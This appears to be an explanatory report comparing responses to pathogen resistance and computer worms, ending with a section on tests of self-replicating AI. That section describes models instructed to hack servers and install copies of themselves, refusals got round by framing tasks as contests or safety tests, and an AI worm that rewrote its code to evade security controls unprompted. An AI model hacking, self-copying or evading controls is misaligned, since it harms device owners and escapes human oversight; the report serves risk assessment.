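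Kennedy and Read also argue that vaccines attack more targets than drugs do. A drug often blocks one step in a pathogen's chemistry, while a vaccine can provoke immune responses to many sites on several proteins. After a tetanus booster, one person may have about 100 different antibodies to the toxin, and the next person will have a different set. A mutant that avoids one person's antibodies may therefore not avoid another's. Laboratory experiments support this argument well. Measles and polio viruses readily escape a single type of antibody in a dish, but neither has escaped its vaccine.

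HIV is another good test, because the same virus has been treated in different ways. Patients who took only zidovudine, an early HIV drug, routinely developed resistant virus. Combinations of drugs largely prevent this if patients take them consistently, even though treatment starts after the virus has multiplied. Attacking several targets at once can therefore make up for acting late. If a patient misses doses, however, drug levels may fall at different rates, and the virus may be exposed to only one drug for a time.

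Early action can also help when there is only one target. In one study, health workers who took zidovudine soon after exposure to HIV had about a fifth of the infection risk of those who did not. Because the study measured infection rather than resistance, it supports the argument less directly than the results with combinations do. Kennedy and Read's mathematical model suggests that early action and multiple targets have a much larger effect together than either has alone.

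Antibiotics usually have neither advantage, and bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from one another. The main estimate of the damage is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024). Its figures for 2021, which *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* repeats, are 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance and 1.14 million attributable to it. The larger figure counts everyone whose fatal illness involved a resistant infection, while the smaller counts only those who would have lived if the drugs had worked on the bacteria.

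*The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on that study, forecasts more than 8.2 million deaths a year associated with resistance by 2050 if governments do nothing more. Since 1990, deaths from resistance have fallen by over half among children under five and risen by 80 percent among people over 70. Resistance itself has become more common, so the fall among children probably reflects fewer serious infections.

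### When vaccines have failed

Kennedy and Read argue that the vaccines pathogens have partly escaped lacked early action, multiple targets or both.

| Disease | Weakness of the vaccine | How the pathogen changed | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease in chickens | Prevented illness but not infection or transmission | Newer strains spread better from vaccinated birds | Farmers needed new vaccines, but US losses kept falling |
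| Hepatitis B | Relied mostly on one site of nine amino acids | Single mutations can evade antibodies | Vaccinated people rarely fall ill |
| Pneumococcal disease | Targeted only the outer coat, in 7 of more than 90 types | A targeted type acquired a different coat | A vaccine against 13 types prevented 30,000 more cases in three years |
| Whooping cough | Newer vaccines had few targets and might not stop transmission | Strains without one target protein became more common | Severe illness is still much rarer among the vaccinated |

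Some of the evidence for vaccine resistance is uncertain. A hepatitis B strain thought to resist the vaccine could not infect vaccinated chimpanzees, and researchers disagree about whether evolution contributed much to the return of whooping cough. In the cases Kennedy and Read examined, vaccination kept most of its health benefits, whereas a drug can be useless to a patient whose infection is resistant to it.

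It is easy to find a weakness in a vaccine after it has failed. The vaccines in use may also be a biased sample, because pathogens that evolve quickly, such as HIV, are the hardest to make vaccines against. Kennedy and Read accept that this bias may exist, but think their two factors could also explain it.

COVID-19 was a fairer test of a 2018 warning that resistance could become more common if new vaccines targeted a single protein or allowed transmission. The mRNA vaccines targeted only the spike protein and allowed transmission. Variants evaded much of the protection against infection, while protection against severe illness held up better. This fits the warning well, but infected people also develop antibodies to the spike protein, so nobody can say how much of the evolution vaccines caused.

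### Why smallpox never escaped its vaccine

No strain of smallpox virus that could spread between vaccinated people ever emerged, even though vaccination began in 1796, about 180 years before eradication.

The smallpox vaccine had both advantages Kennedy and Read describe. It usually protected people before infection, and because it contained a live related virus, it exposed the immune system to many proteins that virus shared with smallpox virus. Smallpox virus also copies its DNA more accurately than viruses such as measles copy their RNA. But accurate copying is not essential for a vaccine to keep working, since measles virus mutates about as fast as other RNA viruses and has not escaped its vaccine either.

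The epidemiologist Angela McLean has pointed out that smallpox and measles had failed to evade natural immunity for thousands of years, and that their vaccines imitate that immunity. How well natural immunity works against a pathogen therefore helps predict whether a vaccine will last. Survivors of smallpox rarely caught it again, whereas people catch flu repeatedly. This pattern does not explain why only some viruses can change the parts that the immune system targets. Part of the answer for measles may be that its surface proteins stop working if they change much.

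### How slower defenders can succeed

The same formula shows why a defence can last even when a pathogen produces variants much faster than people can respond. Suppose an epidemic exposes a trillion copies of a virus to a countermeasure in each generation, the generation interval is 5 days, and μ is again one in 100,000.

| Mutations needed to escape | Expected escape mutants per generation | With the virus population cut 1,000-fold |
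|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001, or one in about 14 years | One in about 14,000 years |

Each additional target in a countermeasure makes a pathogen's escape 100,000 times rarer, and acting early makes it 1,000 times rarer. Halving the 280 days it took to update the American COVID-19 boosters would have been valuable, but would only have doubled the speed of the response.

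These figures assume that the targets are independent and that defenders attack them all at once. If doctors introduce three drugs one at a time, the pathogen can overcome each with a single mutation. One change can also defeat several defences, as when a pneumococcus replaced its capsule. During a long infection in a person with weak immunity, a virus may accumulate many mutations before it meets most of the defences.

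Different kinds of countermeasures are less likely to fail together. A mutation that helps the spike protein evade antibodies does not help the virus spread from an isolated patient. Greater transmissibility is harder to guard against because it weakens isolation, tracing and vaccination at once. If R0 doubles from 3 to 6, the share of transmission that countermeasures must prevent to stop the epidemic from growing rises from 67 to 83 percent.

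The calculation also assumes that variation arises without regard to whether it helps the pathogen escape. Human attackers who knew that escape required three changes could make all three at once. Adding targets would then slow them only by making the necessary changes harder to find.

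## Patching and incident response against computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. It usually gets in through a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. A worm's author can plan ahead, but once released, an ordinary worm keeps using the same methods until someone writes a new version. Worms that use AI models may be less predictable. Defenders' main difficulty with ordinary worms has been responding fast enough.

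### Counterparts of the medical measures

Incident response is the organized work of detecting, containing and removing computer intrusions. Disconnecting an infected machine corresponds to isolating a patient. Blocking one type of network traffic for everybody is more like a lockdown, since it also restricts uninfected machines. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and installing it corresponds to vaccination.

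Investigators also trace infections, using records of past connections to find out how an intruder got in and which machines it reached next. This can be easier than contact tracing in people because it relies on records rather than memory. Worms that try addresses at random are especially easy to notice because they also contact unused addresses, which researchers can monitor to list the senders. Quiet intruders are much harder to trace. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes intrusions that lasted 393 days on average. Organizations commonly keep their records for only 90 days, so the evidence of how the intruder had entered was gone by the time anyone looked.

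The comparison between patches and vaccines is the least exact. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, so a software company can offer it worldwide the day it is ready. Once ready, COVID-19 vaccines took another 11 months to reach half the world's people. A good patch also closes the flaw completely, and its protection does not fade.

Someone has to install a patch on each machine or allow it to install automatically. Installing it may require a restart and may break other programs, so a hospital or factory will often test it first. Some equipment can't be patched because its manufacturer no longer supports it. A patch also protects against only one flaw, and it does not clean a machine that is already infected.

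Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. A new vaccine does not help a virus infect unvaccinated people in this way.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within 10 minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total.

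An earlier worm, Code Red, had infected about 360,000 web servers in July 2001, with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. A machine infected with Code Red had to contact an address and wait for a reply before it could send the worm. Slammer fit in a single small packet of data and needed no reply, so each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After three minutes, Slammer was using so much of the internet's capacity that it slowed its own growth.

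Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks and led to cancelled flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also mentions failures of some Bank of America cash machines and of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Conditions for blocking were nearly ideal, because the worm was easy to recognize and used a network channel that few important services needed. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm. But the filters only relieved the congestion, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filter was in place.

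Patches protected the machines that had them but could do little for the rest. People recover from most infections, whereas an infected computer keeps spreading a worm until someone disconnects or cleans it. Slammer's infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, which means each infected machine infected about five others a minute. At that rate, a machine that stayed connected for an hour and never ran short of targets would infect about 300 others, so herd immunity would require patching 99.7 percent of vulnerable machines. If administrators had patched half of the machines that Slammer infected, the doubling time would have been 17 seconds, still far too short for anyone to respond.

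### How fast a quarantine would have to be

The same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, asked what it would take to contain a worm by blocking its traffic. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. Each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. While nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected, the rate at which each infected machine infects others is

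β = r × N / 2³²,

where r is the number of addresses it tries per second and N is the number of vulnerable machines. For the simulated worm, this comes to one new infection about every 20 minutes.

The researchers measured how far the worm had spread after 24 hours, which they considered the least time specialists would need to produce and distribute a cure. Because a worm that happens to find several targets early can grow much faster than average, they also reported the level of infection that 95 percent of simulated outbreaks stayed below. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines, and 95 percent of outbreaks had infected less than 80 percent.

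The study compared two ways of blocking the worm. One was blacklisting, which means refusing all traffic from addresses known to be infected. It works like isolation, because each infected machine can spread the worm only until the defenders react. The reproduction number is therefore the infection rate, β, multiplied by the reaction time. If each infected machine infects another every 20 minutes, the reproduction number falls below 1 when the defenders react in less than 20 minutes. The simulations gave the same threshold. When the defenders reacted faster than that, the worm infected no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines. When they took two hours or longer, it infected all of them within the day.

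Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognizable piece of the worm's code. Defenders then need to identify the worm only once to stop every copy, including copies from machines they do not know about. This gave them two hours to respond instead of 20 minutes. But if a worm disguised every copy differently, each copy would need its own filter, and content filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

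Faster worms left defenders much less time. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10 percent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer tried more than 1,000 addresses a second but had fewer vulnerable machines to find. By the formula above, it grew about as fast as a worm trying 800 addresses a second would have in the simulated population. That would have left defenders two to three minutes, but they took up to an hour.

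All these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part and is alerted to the worm at the same moment. The researchers also simulated partial deployment, again with the Code Red-like worm and a reaction time of two hours. When the customers of 75 percent of the internet's thousands of separately run networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines. When only the 40 largest internet providers filtered everything that crossed their equipment, it reached less than 5 percent. Most traffic passes through a few large providers, so their filtering protected more machines than filtering by the customers of thousands of smaller networks.

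Filtering by the 100 largest internet providers could not keep infections below 18 percent when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, even if the providers reacted in less than a second. These providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but the worm could keep spreading through the rest all day.

The formula gives the simulated worm a doubling time of about 14 minutes, compared with 37 for the real Code Red. With the real doubling time, the same calculation would allow 53 minutes to isolate each machine. Human responders were too slow even for that. Somebody had to notice and identify the strange traffic, and then the operators of many separate networks had to reconfigure their equipment. Moore and Shannon's data on Code Red suggested that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours. Most of the affected machines got the patch only after 16 days, although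 Microsoft had released it a month before the outbreak. Thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic. But an automatic system can misclassify normal traffic as a worm and cut off healthy machines before anyone has checked. Software companies have made more progress by reducing the number of machines a worm can reach. In 2004, for example, Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, blocking most unrequested connections from outside.

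### WannaCry and Conficker

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting many English hospitals. It used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak.

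Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found that the worm tried to contact a particular web address before doing anything else. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it, hoping to count infections. The worm turned out to stop if the address answered, so about seven hours after the outbreak began, most new copies were shutting themselves down. The registration did not unlock any files or protect machines that could not reach the address. Altered versions appeared within days, but none caused a comparable outbreak.

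Hutchins was quick and skilled, but he was also lucky that the worm's creators had left a simple way to stop it. NotPetya, a more destructive program that appeared on 27 June, had no web address that could be used to stop it. It exploited the same flaw, among other methods, and some machines were still unpatched 105 days after the patch was released. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

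Conficker drew a much more organized response. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared, but the worm still infected millions of computers. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so they could infect patched machines.

Machines infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, to register or block those addresses first. In early 2009 the creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 top-level domains, including those of individual countries. The coalition then had to persuade registries around the world to help, and largely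 succeeded. But infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another without using a web address.

The coalition probably prevented much of the harm that Conficker's creators could have done with so many machines, but cleaning the machines proved harder. Hadi Asghari and colleagues estimated in 2015 that nearly a million were still infected six years after the coalition took over the addresses, although the worm's creators had long since abandoned it. They compared countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Many owners presumably did not know their computers were infected and had little reason to check, since the infection caused them no trouble.

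The Blaster worm, which infected at least 100,000 Windows machines in 2003, persisted in the same way. According to *The Blaster Worm* (2005), it survived clean-up efforts, a removal tool from Microsoft and an "antiworm". The antiworm was a second worm that spread through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install the patch. It was the closest equivalent to a contagious vaccine, but it also clogged networks and changed people's computers without their permission.

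### How fast organizations patch now

Patching has become slower by some measures. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with them in 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median time to patch a listed flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of listed flaws fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with an attack on a software flaw. For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was more common than the use of stolen passwords and other credentials.

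The median number of listed flaws each organization had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts every flaw on every machine separately and reports an increase from 68.7 million to 527.3 million instances in four years. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's report. Part of the increase probably comes from Qualys's records covering more organizations.

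By Abbasi's count, the median case still took only 9 days to close. Verizon's 43 days is much longer because it measures how long an organization takes to fix a flaw on all its machines. The last few machines take the longest, as the last few people do in a vaccination campaign. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) found that 63 percent of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, and 12 percent after 90 days. Qualys argues that patching by hand has reached its limit and that organizations should automate it. The company sells products for automated patching, and Verizon's figures are not fully independent support because they draw on Qualys data. The argument is still plausible, given how much faster attackers have become.

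Google's researchers measure attackers' speed by the time to exploit, which is the time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw. It is negative if the attack came first. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was −7 days in 2025.

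This average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1 percent of all published flaws have a confirmed attack that works remotely. The average of a week before the patch therefore does not apply to a typical flaw. A few extreme cases can also pull the average down. If attackers exploited nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be −7 days. Still, early attacks are common among exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of 138 such flaws from 2023 before a patch existed.

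A patch that arrives after the first attack can still protect most potential victims. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch was available, and three more exploited it afterwards. Organizations that patched promptly could keep out the later groups, but any that the first groups had already broken into also had to find the intruders.

Kutscher reports that the median time between an intrusion and its detection rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 in the cases Mandiant investigated. Organizations that found the intrusion themselves took about 9 days, and those that learned of it from outsiders took 25. These figures mostly concern intruders who were trying to hide, including spies and North Koreans who had got jobs under false identities. A worm as noisy as Slammer would be noticed far sooner.

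### Two emergencies in 2026

WordPress, a program that runs hundreds of millions of websites, received an emergency patch on 17 July 2026 for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard WordPress site without a password. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaw came about an hour and a half later. Researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber, who had discovered the flaw, date the first effective attacks later, but still less than two days after the patch. They had found it with an OpenAI model in about ten hours, using about $25 of computing. This cheap discovery helped defenders because the researchers reported the flaw, but finding it would have been just as cheap for a criminal.

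PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models, according to The Next Web. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) mentions several other companies that saw attempts before the fixes came out. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that working attack code was already online and that security agencies advised operators to patch at once or take their systems offline.

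Confusion continued after the patch was available. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had installed properly. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites to gain time. *PHP releases emergency fixes as some of the world's biggest websites say* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that some of the biggest sites said hackers had targeted them.

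Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. Fast patching and temporary shutdowns may have prevented it. The flaws may also have been harder to use on real sites than people feared, or successful intruders may have kept quiet. A worm needs a flaw that lets outsiders run commands without a password, so the absence of a large worm is encouraging, but it does not show how well the defenders would have done against one.

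### Speed relative to the threat

The table compares the worms with three diseases, but the times run from different starting points: the first cases for SARS, the first report for smallpox, the publication of the genome for COVID-19 and the first infections for the worms.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Time to first countermeasure | Time to wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | 5–6 days | About 4 months, to WHO's global alert | About 7 months, to isolation of the last known chain |
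| Smallpox, eastern Nigeria, 1966 | About 10 days | Days, with an existing vaccine | 3–4 weeks, to the end of the first outbreak |
| COVID-19 | About 3 days | 12 days to the Wuhan lockdown; 332 to public vaccination | About 660 days, to a first dose for half the world |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Patch available 6 months before | Within an hour, for filters at many sites |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Roughly half an hour | Patch available 59 days before | About 7 hours, to registration of the web address |

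The WannaCry doubling time is a rough calculation. Going from one infected machine to 200,000 takes about 18 doublings, so if most infections happened in the first seven hours, each doubling took a little under half an hour on average. The SARS figure describes steady growth, and the early outbreak in Guangdong grew more slowly.

The computer defenders responded much faster in absolute terms, but measured in doubling times of the threat, the filters against Slammer were the slowest response in the table. They took an hour, which is more than 400 of Slammer's doubling times, and the worm needed only about 16 to reach 75,000 machines. The Wuhan lockdown began after about four doubling times of COVID-19, when nearly everyone in the world was still uninfected, and public vaccination began after about 110. Unchecked, the virus would have doubled every 3 days and reached everyone on Earth after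 33 doublings, or about 100 days, so the vaccines could be useful only because restrictions and caution had slowed it first.

Computer defenders, however, had a patch before Code Red, Slammer, WannaCry and Conficker began to spread, whereas nobody had a vaccine for SARS or COVID-19 when those outbreaks began. Installing the patches was the slow part, and nobody can speed that up enough once a worm is doubling every few seconds. Automatic updates would have stopped most of Slammer's infections if they had installed the patch at any time in the preceding six months, but they cannot help against a flaw that attackers find before defenders do.

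## What tests of self-copying AI have shown

Slammer used the same flaw on every machine it infected. An AI replicator could instead examine each machine for a way in. To spread, it would have to take control of another machine, copy its files there and get the copy running. The copy would then have to do the same to a third machine.

The largest files in a copy are the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The copy also needs software to run the model and a harness, a program that lets the model issue commands and read the results. Most capable models need a graphics processor (GPU) with a lot of memory, so many computers that an ordinary worm could infect couldn't run them.

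Most experiments test whether an AI system can copy itself, not whether it would try, because the researchers tell the model to spread and then see how far it gets. The results apply directly to the case of a criminal who gives the same instruction. A system that escaped on its own initiative would also have to be inclined to copy itself.

### From separate tasks to a working copy

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, an early set of tests that broke self-replication into parts: obtaining resources and a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. Models succeeded at many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but worse at setting up copies and keeping access to them.

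The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to complete the whole process. One reason is that small failure rates compound. A model that completes each of eight steps 90 percent of the time, without retries, will complete all eight only 43 percent of the time.

Another team showed in 2025 that an open-weight model could copy itself in 70 percent of attempts if it already had access to the target machine. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, tested whether models could also gain that access themselves. In the tests described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the group told models to break into a server, install a copy of a model there and start it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

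| Model | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
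| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Anthropic's Claude models got a working copy running in 6 percent of runs with Opus 4 and 81 percent with Opus 4.6, nine months later. Each model had only 36 runs, but the 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 2 to 18 percent and 65 to 90 percent, are too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation. The improvement had little to do with hacking, since Opus 4 already took full control of the server in all 36 runs. It failed mostly at ordinary system administration, transferring the weights in only 8 runs and getting a copy working in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all 35.

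In the tests, the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than copying themselves, because their developers keep the Claude and GPT weights on their own servers. An outbreak that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with a weaker model, which succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so as often as GPT-5.4 installed Qwen.

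Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It found a different flaw on each of the three and had no human help after the first instruction. This shows that a copy can go on to copy itself, but one chain does not show how often this would happen. In repeated tests, successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked further servers and succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third, excluding refusals.

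A refusal ends that branch of the chain. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of 114 runs at the second step, but in 327 of 421 at the third. The researchers could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also remove its refusals by training it further.

The targets were easy because each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and a successful break-in exposed the login details needed to take control. Air and colleagues also told the model which server to attack and gave that server enough GPU capacity to run a copy. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory, because few servers on the internet have that capacity and only some of those are vulnerable.

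Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. This is a strong objection to the break-in success rates, but it applies less to the copying, where the newer models had improved most. However, moving 119 gigabytes of weights might itself set off an alarm.

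### A worm that adapted to each machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm that chose its own targets. The researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and internet-connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest chains had seven generations of copies.

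On average, the worm reached a new machine about every eight hours. Growth was roughly linear at first and slowed as the remaining machines became harder to break into. The worm reached half the network in about five days; at a constant rate, it would have taken just under six. A network this small cannot show much about long-term growth, since a worm growing exponentially would fill it in about five doublings.

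The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds because it only had to send out the same small packet. Guan's worm had to study a machine, guess its weakness, write commands, read the results and often start again, with the model generating text at every stage. The model identified the weakness in 82 percent of attempts but took full control in only 44 percent, usually failing because of mistakes in its code. After a failure, other copies could try the same machine again, using passwords that copies elsewhere had found.

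Although Guan's worm was slow, it could attack machines with very different weaknesses because it worked out a method for each target. Earlier worms had a fixed set of methods, which defenders could list and block. Some of the weaknesses were careless settings or default passwords, which no software patch would have fixed. The worm also rewrote its own code a few times to get past security controls, although nobody had told it to.

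Three further machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. It looked up public information about the flaws while running rather than discovering them itself, and for two of the three this information included instructions for an attack. Being able to use recent information still matters when organizations take weeks to install patches.

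The main runs measured the spread of the worm's software but not of the model's weights, because the researchers saved equipment by supplying all the model's computing from a shared pool. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies of the worm on the others relied on a model running elsewhere. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed and started a copy of the model in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have with one GPU.

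The researchers had also written tools that packaged the worm and launched new copies, because the model made frequent errors without them. With the tools, it copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. A criminal could write similar tools, but the result reflects the researchers' engineering as much as the model's abilities.

Every machine had at least one planted weakness, yet more than a third escaped infection in an average run. The network had no antivirus software and no defenders, so the experiment could not test current defences. U of T Engineering News, published by the university where Guan works, nevertheless wrote that these defences are not ready and that every online device is a potential target.

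The test understated the threat in other ways. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they used a model that was far from the best available. According to Gizmodo, they expect similar worms to spread faster as models get better at finding flaws and run more efficiently on devices.

### Small models on household devices

A replicator that needs a large GPU can run on relatively few machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a replicator could run on cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Many of these devices have poor security, and no single company could switch off a model running on all of them.

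Zhou and Freeman first showed that the hardware could run a fairly capable model. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

Researchers also tested whether a model could set up another model on unfamiliar equipment, which conventional malware cannot do. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another test, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Through these notes, copies could pass on what earlier ones had learned, whereas a virus passes on only its genes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first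 generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones.

The full test took place on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. But GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, and is itself much too large to run on a television box. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

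The eight machines required no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat their results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, judged the experiment more harshly, calling it "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models and that the models were instructed to spread.

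Kurtzer is right that the test did not show a small model spreading by itself. The orders given to the model matter less, because someone who wanted to release a worm would also give orders. The open, password-free access is a more serious limitation of the test, but many real devices are almost as exposed. Criminals had already built Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, largely from cheap television boxes and routers.

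Zhou and Freeman calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with each copy spread across 15 devices. According to 量子位, they estimated its combined output at only about that of 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Such a network would be hard to shut down but would have little computing power for its size.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, about the pace of early COVID-19, it would spread from one device to two million in two months. They also estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That forecast covers performance in the simplified test. A real replicator would also have to find devices and break into them without being given access.

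Smaller models need less equipment but are less capable. Saxton installed a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One household experiment proves little, but a self-copying model that made such mistakes would probably not spread far, and one that needed 15 devices for each copy would spread very slowly.

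### Expert estimates of AI-enabled worms

AI could also make worms more common without being part of them. A person might use a model to find a serious software flaw, then write an ordinary worm that exploits it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, estimated how much damage this could cause.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main bottleneck is the "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and requires no action by the victim. The leaked attack code behind WannaCry and NotPetya is an example. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think that worse versions of either could have caused about $100 billion.

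In a survey conducted between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records considered a world in which AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a world with no further AI progress. Their median estimate of total damage that year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

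The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They had read an earlier version of the report, so their agreement with its assessment of the size of the risk is not fully independent evidence. The default scenario assumed that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards. Respondents expected safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders to reduce the risk, but disagreed about how much.

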